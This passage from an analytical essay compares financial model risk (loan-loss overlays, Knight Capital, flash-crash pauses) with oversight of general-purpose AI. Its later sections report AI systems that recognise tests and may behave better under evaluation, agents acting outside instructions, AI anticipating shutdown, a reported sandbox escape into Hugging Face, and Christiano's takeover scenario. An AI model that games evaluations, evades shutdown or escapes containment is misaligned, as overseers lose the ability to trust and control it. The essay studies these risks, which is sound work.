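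There is better evidence that some banks used overlays to smooth their reported profits. At the end of 2023, banks with higher profits before loan losses had larger overlays, but the reserves calculated by their models showed no such pattern. A bank that adds to its reserves in a good year can release them in a bad one, which evens out its profits. The larger overlays could instead reflect riskier lending by more profitable banks, but then the reserves from their models should probably have been larger too. The ECB treats the pattern as a sign of earnings management, but still recommends overlays for risks with too little data to model.

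How well an overlay works depends heavily on how the bank builds it. Suppose a trade war bankrupts some exporters but leaves GDP unchanged. A bank that feeds only a GDP forecast into its model will see no extra risk, while one that identifies the exporters it lends to and estimates how many might fail will have a reason for the amount it adds. In the ECB's view, about a third of the banks still relied too heavily on purely subjective judgement.

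Only about half of the banks let their overlays affect, even partly, which loans they classified as significantly riskier. Under IFRS 9, a loan normally needs a reserve for the losses expected over the next year, but once its risk has risen significantly, the reserve must cover the losses expected over the rest of its life. Suppose a bank would lose 60% of a five-year, €10,000 loan in a default, and now thinks the yearly risk of default has doubled from 2% to 4%. An overlay that doubles the one-year reserve brings it to €240, while a lifetime reserve would be about €1,100, ignoring repayments and interest. The other banks could therefore add an overlay for a risk without setting aside the larger reserve.

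In September 2025, the UK regulator was still warning that current risks differ from those banks' models were built to capture, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PRA issues Dear CFO letter on IFRS 9 expected credit losses* (2025). A temporary overlay can easily become a permanent substitute for a better model.

### Judgement in the Bank of England's forecasts

Central banks face a similar problem. UK inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, far above the Bank of England's forecast a year earlier, and the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its methods. In his 2024 report, *Forecasting for Monetary Policy Making and Communication at the Bank of England*, he found that the Bank's forecasts had become less accurate, but that other central banks had made similar errors.

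Bernanke criticised the Bank's main economic model and its outdated software. Staff and policymakers used a lot of judgement to make up for the model's weaknesses. This may well have improved individual forecasts, but it also made the weaknesses easier to tolerate. The published forecasts already include the judgement, so the Bank cannot tell from their errors alone whether it helped. It would need to compare the published forecasts with what the model would have forecast without the judgement.

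He recommended that staff regularly examine large forecast errors and ask whether the cause was a change in the economy, a fault in the model or a bad judgement. Each cause calls for a different response. If the model is at fault, another judgemental adjustment next quarter may only hide the problem again.

### When Zillow's staff had less room to correct prices

Taking away overrides can be risky too. Zillow, a US property website, bought, renovated and resold homes, using an algorithm to help predict what each would sell for months later. In November 2021 it announced that it would close this business, after writing down the value of its homes by $304 million in the previous quarter because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get.

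Press reports at the time said that Zillow had limited how far its pricing staff could correct the algorithm's figures while it was trying to buy homes faster. Staff corrections might have helped, since a local analyst could notice a bad street or a cooling market before it showed up in the sales data. But the reports relied largely on people inside the company, and Zillow's own explanation was that house prices were much harder to forecast than it had expected. Without knowing what staff would have offered for the same homes, it is impossible to say how much money they would have saved. They might also have raised some offers, given the pressure to buy.

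### When an override is likely to help

Having information that the model lacks seems to matter most. The suppliers did better than the model only with customers on whom it had little data, and the sales forecasters did best when they made large changes to the forecasts, probably for specific reasons. A vague feeling that the model is wrong is a much weaker basis for an override. In a crisis, a person may know that the model's data no longer apply without knowing the right figure. The better override may then be to lend less or widen the range of forecasts, as Bank A's analysts in effect did when they declined to project losses from falling house prices.

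It also helps if the person has no stake in a particular answer. A stake in accuracy is probably useful, though, and the suppliers had one because they would lose their own money if a customer did not pay. But their judgement of credit risk was worst where they were competing for customers, and the rating agencies stood to lose business if their ratings were too strict. Individual employees can also have a stake in a particular answer. The slides for *Rise of the Machines* cite earlier research showing that loan officers have an incentive to manipulate the information they enter so that applications get approved.

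Firms need a record of what the model recommended, what the person changed and why, and what happened afterwards. Good records seem to be rare. In a survey of forecasters that Fildes and Goodwin cite, 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. The credit-scoring company in the slider experiment did not record how people moved the slider, so Costello and colleagues had to infer it from the amounts lent. The EBA's *IFRS 9 implementation by EU institutions* (2023), a review by the EU's banking regulator, shows that banks often had backtests of their loss models but seldom changed anything as a result.

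Even a perfect record of its overrides would teach a bank more about the routine ones than about those it makes in a crisis. A sales team can learn from thousands of adjustments a year whether it tends to be too optimistic, but a bank that carefully recorded its overlays in 2020 has only one pandemic to learn from, and governments may provide different support next time.

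## Whether people can intervene in AI systems in time

In 2020, a bank could debate its loan-loss overlay for weeks because nothing irreversible happened in the meantime. An automated trading system may lose more than a firm can afford before anyone has time to discuss the problem. Good judgement and private information helped some people improve on a model's decisions, but they can't help someone who learns of the problem too late to act.

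To stop a faulty system, someone has to notice the fault, understand it well enough to choose a response, have the authority to act, and have another way to do the system's work. Suppose a lender's AI system approves small loans automatically, and a fault makes it approve every applicant. An employee may see approvals double and assume that an advertisement worked. If she suspects a fault, she may not know whether it lies in the AI system or in the data it receives. She may need permission from a manager she can't reach. And if the lender no longer employs enough loan officers, switching the system off means turning customers away.

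The delays add up. If a fault does damage at a steady rate, then

damage = damage per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to understand + minutes to get permission + minutes to switch over)

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the trading software of Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, sent millions of unwanted orders to the market in about 45 minutes. Knight ultimately lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) sets out the findings of the Securities and Exchange Commission. (Knight settled without admitting or denying them.)

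The program at fault split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In 2003, Knight stopped using one part of the program but left it on its servers. It later moved the function that counted completed trades, so the old part could no longer detect when an order was complete. In late July 2012, a technician copied new code to only seven of the eight servers. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old part, and on the eighth server that setting still switched it on. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades.

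Knight had warning before the market opened at 9:30 that morning. Starting at about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the program and an error. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but their monitoring tool did not display the limit, and heavy trading delayed its figures.

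Understanding the fault was harder. The account collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where these trades came from. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This was a natural guess because the new code was the latest change, but removing it activated the old code on those servers too. The technicians also had no clear guidance about when to disconnect the program from the market, so they looked for the fault while it kept trading.

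By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and shorted another $3.15 billion. Its positions had grown by an average of about $2.5 million a second, a rate that would have taken the account past its $2 million limit within the first second. A control that blocked new orders at the limit could have prevented nearly all of the loss. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for this program. Each minute of delay cost about $10 million on average, although some of the loss presumably came from closing the positions afterwards.

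Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its teams mistakenly used test data in live trading. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could also send bad orders. In announcing Knight's $12 million penalty, the SEC (2013) criticised the firm for reacting too narrowly to earlier incidents.

### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, during the flash crash, a brief plunge in US share prices, software at the futures exchange CME stopped trading in the E-mini, a contract that tracks the S&P 500. The Institute for Financial Markets (IFM) puts the stop at 2:45:28 p.m., exactly when the contract reached its lowest price of the day. For five seconds, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. Prices then recovered.

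The pause is meant to interrupt a chain reaction of stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a chosen level. Suppose buyers will take 100 contracts at $100, another 100 at $99, and so on down. Someone sells 100 contracts, so the highest price a buyer will pay falls to $99. That triggers a stop order for 200 contracts, which uses up the buyers at $99 and $98 and lowers the price to $97. This triggers another stop order, for 300 contracts, which lowers the price to $94. One ordinary sale has led to a 6% fall without any new information about the contract's value.

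The exchange holds all these orders, so its software can work out the chain before executing it. According to the CFTC, the US futures regulator, trading pauses if the chain could move the price by more than a set amount, which gives new orders time to arrive.

The exchange had decided beforehand what would count as a warning and how to respond, so at 2:45 p.m. nobody had to work out why people were selling or ask for permission. The CFTC's page for *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists preliminary findings from 12 days after the crash and the main findings from 30 September, 147 days after it.

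The timing does not prove that the pause caused the recovery, since low prices might have attracted buyers anyway. A joint advisory committee to the two regulators thought the pause had worked well, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, but added that five seconds might be too short if a big news event set off the fall. A pause helps if willing buyers need a moment to react, but it cannot create buyers for something that has really lost its value.

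### What a halt costs

A halt based on a simple limit will sometimes stop a system that is working properly. Let p be the probability that the fault is real, L the loss avoided by stopping now instead of investigating first, and C the cost of stopping for no reason. Stopping at once is better on average if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means

p > C / (L + C)

At Knight's average rate of loss, leaving the system running during a ten-minute investigation would cost about $100 million. If a needless stop cost $2 million (an invented figure), it would be worth stopping before investigating on any suspicion above 2%. For a faulty AI system that approves small loans, the same delay might cost €500 and a needless stop €2,000 in lost business, so the lender should investigate first unless it is at least 80% sure that something is wrong.

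Stopping a whole market affects many people who have done nothing wrong. On 22 August 2013, a technical failure halted trading on the Nasdaq exchange from 12:14 to 3:25 p.m. Its main index ended the day only 0.2% above where it had frozen, so the halt seems to have done little harm to prices. The halt might have done far more harm in a week like the one of 6 August 2007, when many hedge funds urgently needed to sell.

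Circuit breakers, the rules that halt trading when a market falls by a set amount, can also make traders sell sooner if they know the threshold. If trading will stop after a fall of 10% and the price is already down 9%, a fund that needs cash has a good reason to sell immediately. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, warns that fast AI reactions could interact with circuit breakers and make the disruption worse. Even an AI trader that worked correctly could cause this by predicting better than people when a halt was close.

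### How much a human reviewer can catch

In *AI and financial stability*, Danielsson (2025) distinguishes AI that assists a person who makes every decision ("in the loop") from AI that operates while a person supervises and can step in ("on the loop"). He thinks finance still largely uses the first arrangement but is moving towards the second, in which the supervisor has to notice the bad decisions among a much larger number of good ones.

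Suppose an AI agent makes 10,000 decisions a day and ten of them are seriously wrong. Reviewing every decision for one minute would take 167 hours, or a full eight-hour day for 21 people. A filter that flags nine of the ten bad decisions and 2% of the good ones would leave about 209 to review, but only one in 23 of those would be bad. After a few weeks of false alarms, reviewers may give the flags little more attention than Knight's staff gave the emails. Breeden said in June 2026 that relying on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes was "unlikely to be realistic".

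A second AI system could do the initial check, but Kim and colleagues found that models tend to accept wrong answers they would have given themselves.

Even an attentive reviewer can judge only what she can see. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents had acted outside their instructions. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026, reported that overseeing the most advanced models is getting more difficult. Danielsson thinks the explanations AI systems give for their decisions can help, but that they are partial and often misleading. A reviewer who relies on them could notice a problem and still make the wrong repair, as Knight's technicians did.

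### When a bank cannot do without its AI

Danielsson (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability*, doubts that banks can keep any promise to always have a person in charge. In his account, managers come to trust AI because it does very simple tasks extremely well, and then they give it harder ones. As long as it saves enough money, it becomes essential whatever senior managers want, because a firm that avoids it will earn less than its competitors.

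Once other systems depend on the AI, switching it off might cause more disruption than leaving it on. Danielsson adds that AI systems at many institutions may be interacting, and that an AI system may anticipate attempts to shut it down and adapt to them. He concludes that such systems "cannot simply be turned off" the way an exchange suspends trading.

Shutting down a bank's AI would do the most harm in a crisis, when the bank would also have the most reason to distrust it. Danielsson notes that people in a crisis treat a missing payment as evidence that the bank is in trouble, rather than its software. He is writing about cyber attacks, but a deliberate shutdown could also start a rumour that the bank is failing.

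Staff may also lose the ability to take over from AI systems. Danielsson argues that automation can remove junior jobs in risk and operations, which would weaken oversight over time. This is plausible, since senior staff usually learned to recognise errors by doing the work themselves, but he gives no measurements. The loss would also matter less for tasks that people did badly anyway. At the large US car lender, for example, loans approved by a machine did better than loans approved by people. A bank could measure the effect by having staff handle a random sample of cases each month without the AI and tracking their errors, which would also keep them in practice.

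Danielsson's argument is much stronger for some uses than for others. If a bank's AI drafts documents or searches files, the bank can switch it off for a day and work more slowly. Managing a bank's cash is different, because payments have to go out on time. Danielsson says treasury departments, which manage this cash, are already among the largest users of AI in banks. But dependence is most dangerous where the AI has authority to move the money as well as forecast tomorrow's payments.

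Someone outside the bank may also be able to shut off its access to an AI system. Financial Institutions News' *BoE suggests AI "kill switch" needed* (2026) reports that the US government had recently cut the UK off from the most advanced Claude models. A bank that had built a service on one of those models would have needed a replacement even if the model was working properly.

Breeden raised several possible fallbacks when discussing cyber attacks. Important firms might keep completely separate backup systems, or one institution might take over another's basic functions, as under a programme that Ukraine launched in 2022. With a similar backup, a bank would lose less by switching off a faulty AI system. This lowers C in the rule for halts, so the bank could justify acting on a weaker suspicion. A backup that ran the same model would be much less useful, since it might well have the same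 fault.

### Kill switches for AI traders

In the same speech, Breeden asked, without answering, whether AI trading needs guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches". These would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to simulate how an agent's design affects herding, and she suggested that this work could also explore guardrails. Financial Institutions News describes a somewhat different idea, that the Bank of England might require organisations to build kill switches into their own AI, which would stop one system or firm rather than the whole market.

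Companies have started to build kill switches for AI agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product that can stop a single request, an agent or a whole company's account. It then blocks the credentials, such as passwords, that the agent needs to continue. The company behind it says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. Blocking credentials is safer than trusting an agent to obey an order to stop, but it works only for the routes the operator knows about.

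In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a more drastic measure, AI chips that would not run without a valid licence. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist, but that the think tank says they would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

People still have to decide when to use these switches. Knight's staff could presumably have disconnected their program at any point in the 45 minutes, but they had no rule for when to do so. For an AI trader, the rule could be a limit on its positions or orders per second, which a broker or exchange could enforce without the AI's cooperation.

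A kill switch would work well against a single runaway system. It would do less in a repeat of August 2007, when limits on borrowing caused many of the sales. In such a week, a kill switch that blocks new purchases would be fairly safe, but one that makes every AI trader sell its holdings would add to the selling.

### How AI could help supervisors act faster

Danielsson estimates that AI agents will react to a shock within milliseconds or seconds, and that institutions will withdraw money over minutes or hours. The official response takes days or weeks. Supervisors still depend largely on PDF reports, database extracts, inspections and conversations.

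Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, use game theory, which works out what each institution should do given what the others may do. They find that AI makes crises faster and more severe. A small invented example shows how. Suppose a bank can sell an asset now for 95. If it waits and the other banks also wait, the asset will be worth 100, but if they sell, it will be worth 60. With q as the probability that the others wait, the bank should wait only if

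100q + 60(1 − q) > 95

or when q is above 87.5%. If every bank puts q at 90%, they all hold on and the market stays calm. If some bad news lowers q to 85%, they should all sell. People might take days to reach this conclusion, and some of them would reach a different one, whereas similar AI systems might all reach it within seconds. The speed can also help, because AI systems that quickly conclude the others will wait may buy and stop a small fall from growing.

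Danielsson suggests that central banks should offer emergency funding that starts automatically, since a bank's AI might act before the bank's chief executive could answer a call from the central bank's governor. If this funding guarantees that the asset will be worth at least 90, waiting is better whenever q is above 50%, so the same bad news no longer starts a run. Like the five-second pause, the guarantee works even if no one has diagnosed the problem. But banks might take less care over what they buy if they expect to be rescued. A guarantee of 95 or more would remove any reason to sell early, but it would also remove much of the reason to be careful.

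AI might also speed up the steps that nobody can arrange in advance. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) write that it gives the authorities new tools as well as new problems. Danielsson proposes linking supervisors' AI systems directly to those of banks, so that a supervisor could test how each bank's system would respond to a shock. The combined results might show, for example, that ten banks all planned to sell the same bonds, which no bank could see alone. The hedge funds of August 2007 lacked this information about one another. Breeden suggested something similar, a simulated "digital twin" of the financial system that supervisors could use to explore what might go wrong under current conditions.

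Such tests would be less useful if the banks' AI systems acted differently in a real crisis, and Breeden pointed to evidence that some models behave differently in testing. The supervisor's own AI might have the same gaps as the banks'. Danielsson expects most authorities to end up using the same few models as the firms they oversee, and to take the resulting agreement as evidence that all is well. An automatic facility has an advantage here because a fall in prices triggers it, whether or not any model predicted the fall.

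## Where general-purpose AI differs from a financial model

A default model produces one number about one kind of event, and the lender learns within about a year how accurate it was. A language model may draft a loan contract, repair a hospital's software and answer a shopper's complaint in the same minute. The failures of 2007–09 and 2020 involved the narrower kind of system. The lessons from those failures may be too weak or too strong for general-purpose AI, and some depend on protections that banks have and AI developers lack.

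### Errors that are hard to count

*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) sets out how US banks should check their models. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued it after the financial crisis. Banks usually call it SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. Its guiding principle is "effective challenge", which means that knowledgeable people with no stake in the answer examine a model and have enough influence to get it changed.

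Validation is the work of confirming that a model performs as intended. Reviewers assess the model's design and data, monitor it in use, and compare its outputs with what later happened. The regulators called this comparison outcomes analysis, and it includes backtests.

In April 2026, the two agencies and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It keeps the three parts and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, which the regulators called "novel and rapidly evolving".

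A bank could still try the same steps on a language model, for example one that summarises contracts.

| Validation step | Needs real outcomes? | For a model that summarises contracts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewing the design, data and assumptions | No | Difficult, because the developer keeps much of this secret |
| Changing inputs to see how the output responds | No | Possible, for example by rewording a clause |
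| Checking the software and data feeds | No | Possible for the bank's own systems |
| Comparing the output with another model's | No | Possible, but both models may make the same mistake |
| Analysing overrides | Partly | The bank can count corrections, but must find out which were right |
| Outcomes analysis, including backtests | Yes | Possible only if people agree on what counts as an error |

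The lender with 10,000 loans can easily do the last step. Its model predicts 200 defaults in a year, and if defaults were independent, the actual number would fall between about 173 and 227 in 19 years out of 20. The range is wider because borrowers share the same economy, but 500 defaults would still be a good reason to investigate.

Suppose a language model summarises 1,000 contracts and gets 1% of them seriously wrong. The reviewers who check the summaries also make mistakes. If they catch 70% of the bad summaries and wrongly reject 3% of the good ones, they will reject about 37 in total. If the model's error rate then doubles to 2%, they will reject about 43, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the default rate on 1,000 loans doubled from 1% to 2%, there would be 20 defaults instead of 10, which is much harder to miss.

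Even where outcomes exist, they may arrive too late. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank should validate any material change to a model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5 in October and two more models in November. A bank that used the September model to assess one-year loans would not have full results until long after newer models had come out. Testing on old loans is not fully reliable either, because a language model's training data probably includes accounts of the last crisis.

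This strengthens the lesson about confident error. Subprime lenders eventually learned from defaults that their models were wrong, but a bank might use a faulty summariser for years without finding out. The evidence on overrides is also harder to apply, because the bank cannot calculate an override's value without knowing the right answer.

However, plenty of AI work does have clear outcomes, such as code that can be tested and forecasts that can be checked against events. Outcome data also did little to protect lenders in 2006, because nearly all of it came from years of rising house prices. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned in 2011 that estimates of risk can become too optimistic in good times. In the first months of an unprecedented crisis, a default model therefore has hardly more relevant evidence behind it than a language model. Its advantage comes later, when people can use data on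 the new defaults to correct it.

### Systems that can recognise a test

A credit scorecard gives a validator and a loan officer the same answer if they enter the same figures. A language model's answer can also depend on the text around the task, which may include signs that the task is a test.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could spot those signs. It asked each model to judge which of 746 records of AI systems at work came from tests (413) and which came from real use (333). On the AUC scale, where random guessing scores 50%, the models scored between 76% and 89%. For each of the three companies whose models it compared over time, the newest model did best.

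A different mixture of records could change the ranking, because all the models tended to rate conversations written by Claude models as more natural. Li and colleagues also measured only whether models can recognise a test, not whether recognising one changes their behaviour. But they cite experiments in which researchers changed models' safety-related behaviour by altering the internal signals associated with recognising a test.

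If an AI agent behaves even slightly better when it recognises a test, the results could be much less informative. Suppose an agent breaks a trading limit in 1% of real sessions. If it behaved the same way in tests, it would have only a 5% chance of passing 300 in a row, so a clean record would be fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 1%. But if it recognises 80% of the tests and never breaks the limit in those, the chance of a clean record rises to 55%. Making the tests harder to recognise would help more than running more of the same kind.

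Simulating everyday use is perhaps the nearest thing a language model has to a backtest. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares such simulations with traditional tests of GPT-5.2. On three measures of test awareness, the rates in the simulations were at most 2.6 times those in real use. They were generally much closer to the real rates than the rates in traditional tests were. But the simulations share a backtest's main weakness, because everyday use contains few crises.

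Tests of extreme situations are especially hard to disguise. The UK AI Security Institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to AI. A model could reasonably suspect that such a task is a test. A bank testing how an agent would manage its cash during a payment system collapse has the same problem, because it has to simulate the collapse.

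People have also gamed the tests that banks apply to financial models. In his course slides, Osterrieder (2025) cites the "London Whale" affair, in which JPMorgan traders changed a risk model to reduce the risk it reported. Customers of rating agencies could look for a more lenient one. The 2011 guidance warns that a model's users are less likely to question a result that benefits them.

These cases show that supervisors have long used tests that staff could anticipate. But in each case the model itself did not change, and an honest validator could rerun it. With an AI agent, both the staff and the system may behave differently under examination. Danielsson describes this as a two-stage problem, in which the supervisor must control the firm and the firm must control its AI. He says AI might adjust a portfolio to pass a stress test, which simulates a crisis, without changing the underlying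 risk or breaking any rule.

Danielsson also argues that fines, prison and lost bonuses restrain people but not AI. That is true, but a developer can retrain a model that misbehaves, at least once someone has noticed. Unlike a bank examining its traders, testers can also run the same AI model thousands of times, changing one detail at a time, which may show which details affect its behavior.

### One model in many sectors

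In 2007, securities, debt and forced sales spread the effects of faulty credit models beyond lending. One language model can serve banks, hospitals and power companies, so a fault in it could reach all of them without passing through a market.

Suppose five sectors each have a 1% chance of a severe AI failure each year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five happen in the same year is 1 in 10 billion. If a tenth of each sector's risk comes from a fault in a model they all share, the chance is about 1 in 1,000. Someone who studied only one sector would see a 1% risk in both cases. Under the US guidance, a bank should consider how its own models depend on the same data, assumptions or methods, but it cannot do this for the models that a hospital or a power company uses.

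Switching to models that anyone can download may not solve the problem. Danielsson notes that developers train these on much the same data as the leading commercial models.

The best-known argument that shared dependence on AI could end in catastrophe is *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He begins by arguing that machine learning makes it easier to pursue goals people can measure, such as reducing reported crime, than the goals they really care about, such as preventing crime. As AI grows more capable, he argues, this gap could widen until people lose much of their influence over where society is heading.

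The second half of the essay is about sudden failure. Training tests many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that sought influence for its own sake would also score well, because doing good work is an effective way to gain influence. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems, but thought it very plausible that it would by default.

Meanwhile, society would come to depend on automated systems. People would correct small failures, and if they did this well, they might never see a medium-sized failure to warn them of a larger one. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack could then disrupt a few systems. Their failures would change conditions for other systems, which would move further from their training data and fail as well. Christiano calls this a "correlated automation failure". Once people could no longer recover from such a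 failure, any systems that seek influence would have little reason to keep cooperating.

The chain of failures does not require any AI system to have goals of its own. Financial history supports this part of the argument, since losses spread between hedge funds in much the same way in August 2007. In a related argument, Danielsson says that a cyberattack a bank could handle on a calm day might become a crisis on a day like 1 October 2008 or 16 March 2020, when markets were already in trouble. Each attack that banks absorb in calm conditions may also make them too confident about the next one.

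Financial models provide no evidence about influence-seeking, because a model that predicts defaults has no goals that influence could serve. For that part of his argument, Christiano relies on reasoning about how training selects behaviour. He acknowledges that influence-seeking might not emerge, because training changes a system gradually and might settle on roughly the intended behaviour before the system is sophisticated enough to seek influence effectively.

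In the comments, Wei Dai argued that this was one story among many and worried that readers would remember it as the only one. Carl Shulman doubted that the slow loss of control in the essay's first half would last. He argued that if people had fairly trustworthy AI, they would use it to build better AI and undo the damage, and if they had already lost the power to do that, they would soon lose nearly everything. He also thought the essay made the outcome sound too mild, since it would end with AI in control of armed force. Christiano agreed that he hadn't made the end state clear, and said that in his median scenario people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

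A more basic objection is that people who use the same model won't necessarily see it fail at the same time. A model that misreads a clause in a mortgage contract may still read an X-ray correctly that day. Kim and colleagues found that different models often make the same mistake on the same question, but this doesn't show that mistakes on unrelated questions coincide. Simultaneous failures are more likely to come from an outage, a bad update, a cyberattack or a government cutting off access.

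In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. Christiano's chain of events is less likely if people respond well to warnings like this one, and he wrote in 2019 that a clear warning might be needed to prompt a response.

### Who pays when the system fails

A bank has several layers of protection against its models' mistakes. Suppose a bank has €100 million of loans, funded by €92 million of deposits and €8 million of capital, which is the owners' money. If it loses €5 million, the owners bear the whole loss. If it loses €12 million, it is €4 million short of what it owes depositors, and deposit insurance protects them up to a limit. If a sound bank can't sell its loans quickly enough to repay everyone who wants cash, a central bank can lend it the money.

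These protections also make failure less likely to spread, because depositors who expect to be repaid have less reason to rush to withdraw their money. The Federal Reserve and OCC suggested in 2011 that banks could hold extra capital to cover model errors. They added that this caution should not be an excuse for failing to fix a bad model.

An AI developer's shareholders also have money to lose. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it joined the stock market in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). But a company can spend the money it raises from selling shares, whereas regulators make a bank keep capital in proportion to its risks. It would also be hard to decide how much capital an AI developer should keep, because the Basel formula relies on records of past losses and there are no comparable records for AI.

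Much of the recent effort has gone into preventing failures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive proposed five principles for AI laws (Amodei, 2026). They cover risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, limits on AI improving itself and a slower pace of development, but not a fund to pay for damage.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve alignment and the security of its model weights. Rojas reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and restricted one model's use inside the company. It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work,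 and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve AI capabilities. The company is continuing smaller-scale research.

Forecasters disagree with Amodei about how much time the training delay buys. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thought this slightly too low. The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept it up throughout a period of rapid progress. By his estimate, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. (These figures come from a model of events that have never happened, so they deserve the same caution as a default model's losses in a crash.)

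On LessWrong, a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just reached a natural gap between training runs. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which suggests investors did not expect the pause to cost much, though share prices move for many reasons.

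The delay is more like a pause in lending than like capital. A bank that stops lending while it repairs its model avoids some future losses, but has no more money to cover losses on the loans it has already made. The delay likewise leaves Anthropic's existing models in use. But prevention matters more where money cannot repair the damage. If thieves copied a model's weights, no payment could get every copy back, so better security might be worth more than a large reserve.

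State laws add some outside scrutiny. California already requires developers to report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), published by The Paypers. Neither deadline would have helped Knight Capital, which lost its money in 45 minutes. A report could still protect other users of the same model if the authorities pass on the warning and the fault takes days or weeks to cause harm elsewhere. New York's law applies to companies with revenue above $500 million and fines them up to $1 million for a first violation, less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The fine gives developers some reason to report but would cover very little damage.

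Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, under the first state law of this kind, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit might find weak security or a safety promise that a company has not kept. It will be less useful for predicting how a model would act in a crisis, because auditors will have no outcomes to check their predictions against and models may be able to distinguish tests from real use. The auditors' independence will also matter, since developers who choose and pay their own auditors could shop around for a lenient one. Amodei has proposed that government agencies license outside testers, which might reduce that risk.

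Banks did not always have their protections either. The United States created federal deposit insurance in 1933, after thousands of banks had failed, and banks still had too little capital in 2008. AI may therefore lack equivalent protections in 2026 only because the industry is young. Most AI errors are also small enough for users to bear. But finance survived the crises that led to its protections, while Christiano's concern is a failure from which people could not recover. For a hospital or a power company, the best substitute for capital may be staff and equipment that can do the work without AI, though Christiano thought that reducing dependence on AI this much might be very expensive.

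### Language models inside banks

Some of these differences disappear when a bank uses the AI model. If an AI agent approves bad loans, the bank's owners lose money just as they would if a logistic model had approved them. Capital and deposit insurance protect depositors in both cases. However, nobody has enough loss records to say whether banks hold enough capital to cover AI agents' mistakes.

Banks have the larger gap in validation. The 2026 guidance leaves each US bank to decide, under its own risk management practices, how to control generative AI and agents. KPMG reports that the regulators plan to request information about these systems, which might lead to new guidance. Even the old guidance would have missed many uses, because it defined a model as something that produces quantitative estimates, and a chatbot that drafts a letter to a struggling borrower doesn't produce any. The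 regulators did still want banks to keep rigorous controls on less quantitative methods.

The boundary is harder to apply when one system's output becomes another's input. Suppose a language model reads a small firm's accounts and rates its management from 1 to 5, and a default model uses that rating as an input. The guidance covers the default model, including the quality of its inputs, but not the language model that produced the rating. If a new version of the language model rated every firm's management half a point higher, the default model would misestimate the firms' risk even though neither their prospects nor the economy had changed.

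On the other hand, loans have outcomes to check ratings against, which most language-model work lacks. A bank could have the language model rate a random half of its applicants and staff rate the other half, then compare how well the two sets of ratings predicted defaults. It would need to keep the same version of the model throughout, or at least record which version rated each applicant. The results would be more relevant to that bank than any general test of AI, but after a trial in a calm year, the bank still wouldn't know how well the model predicts defaults in a bad year.
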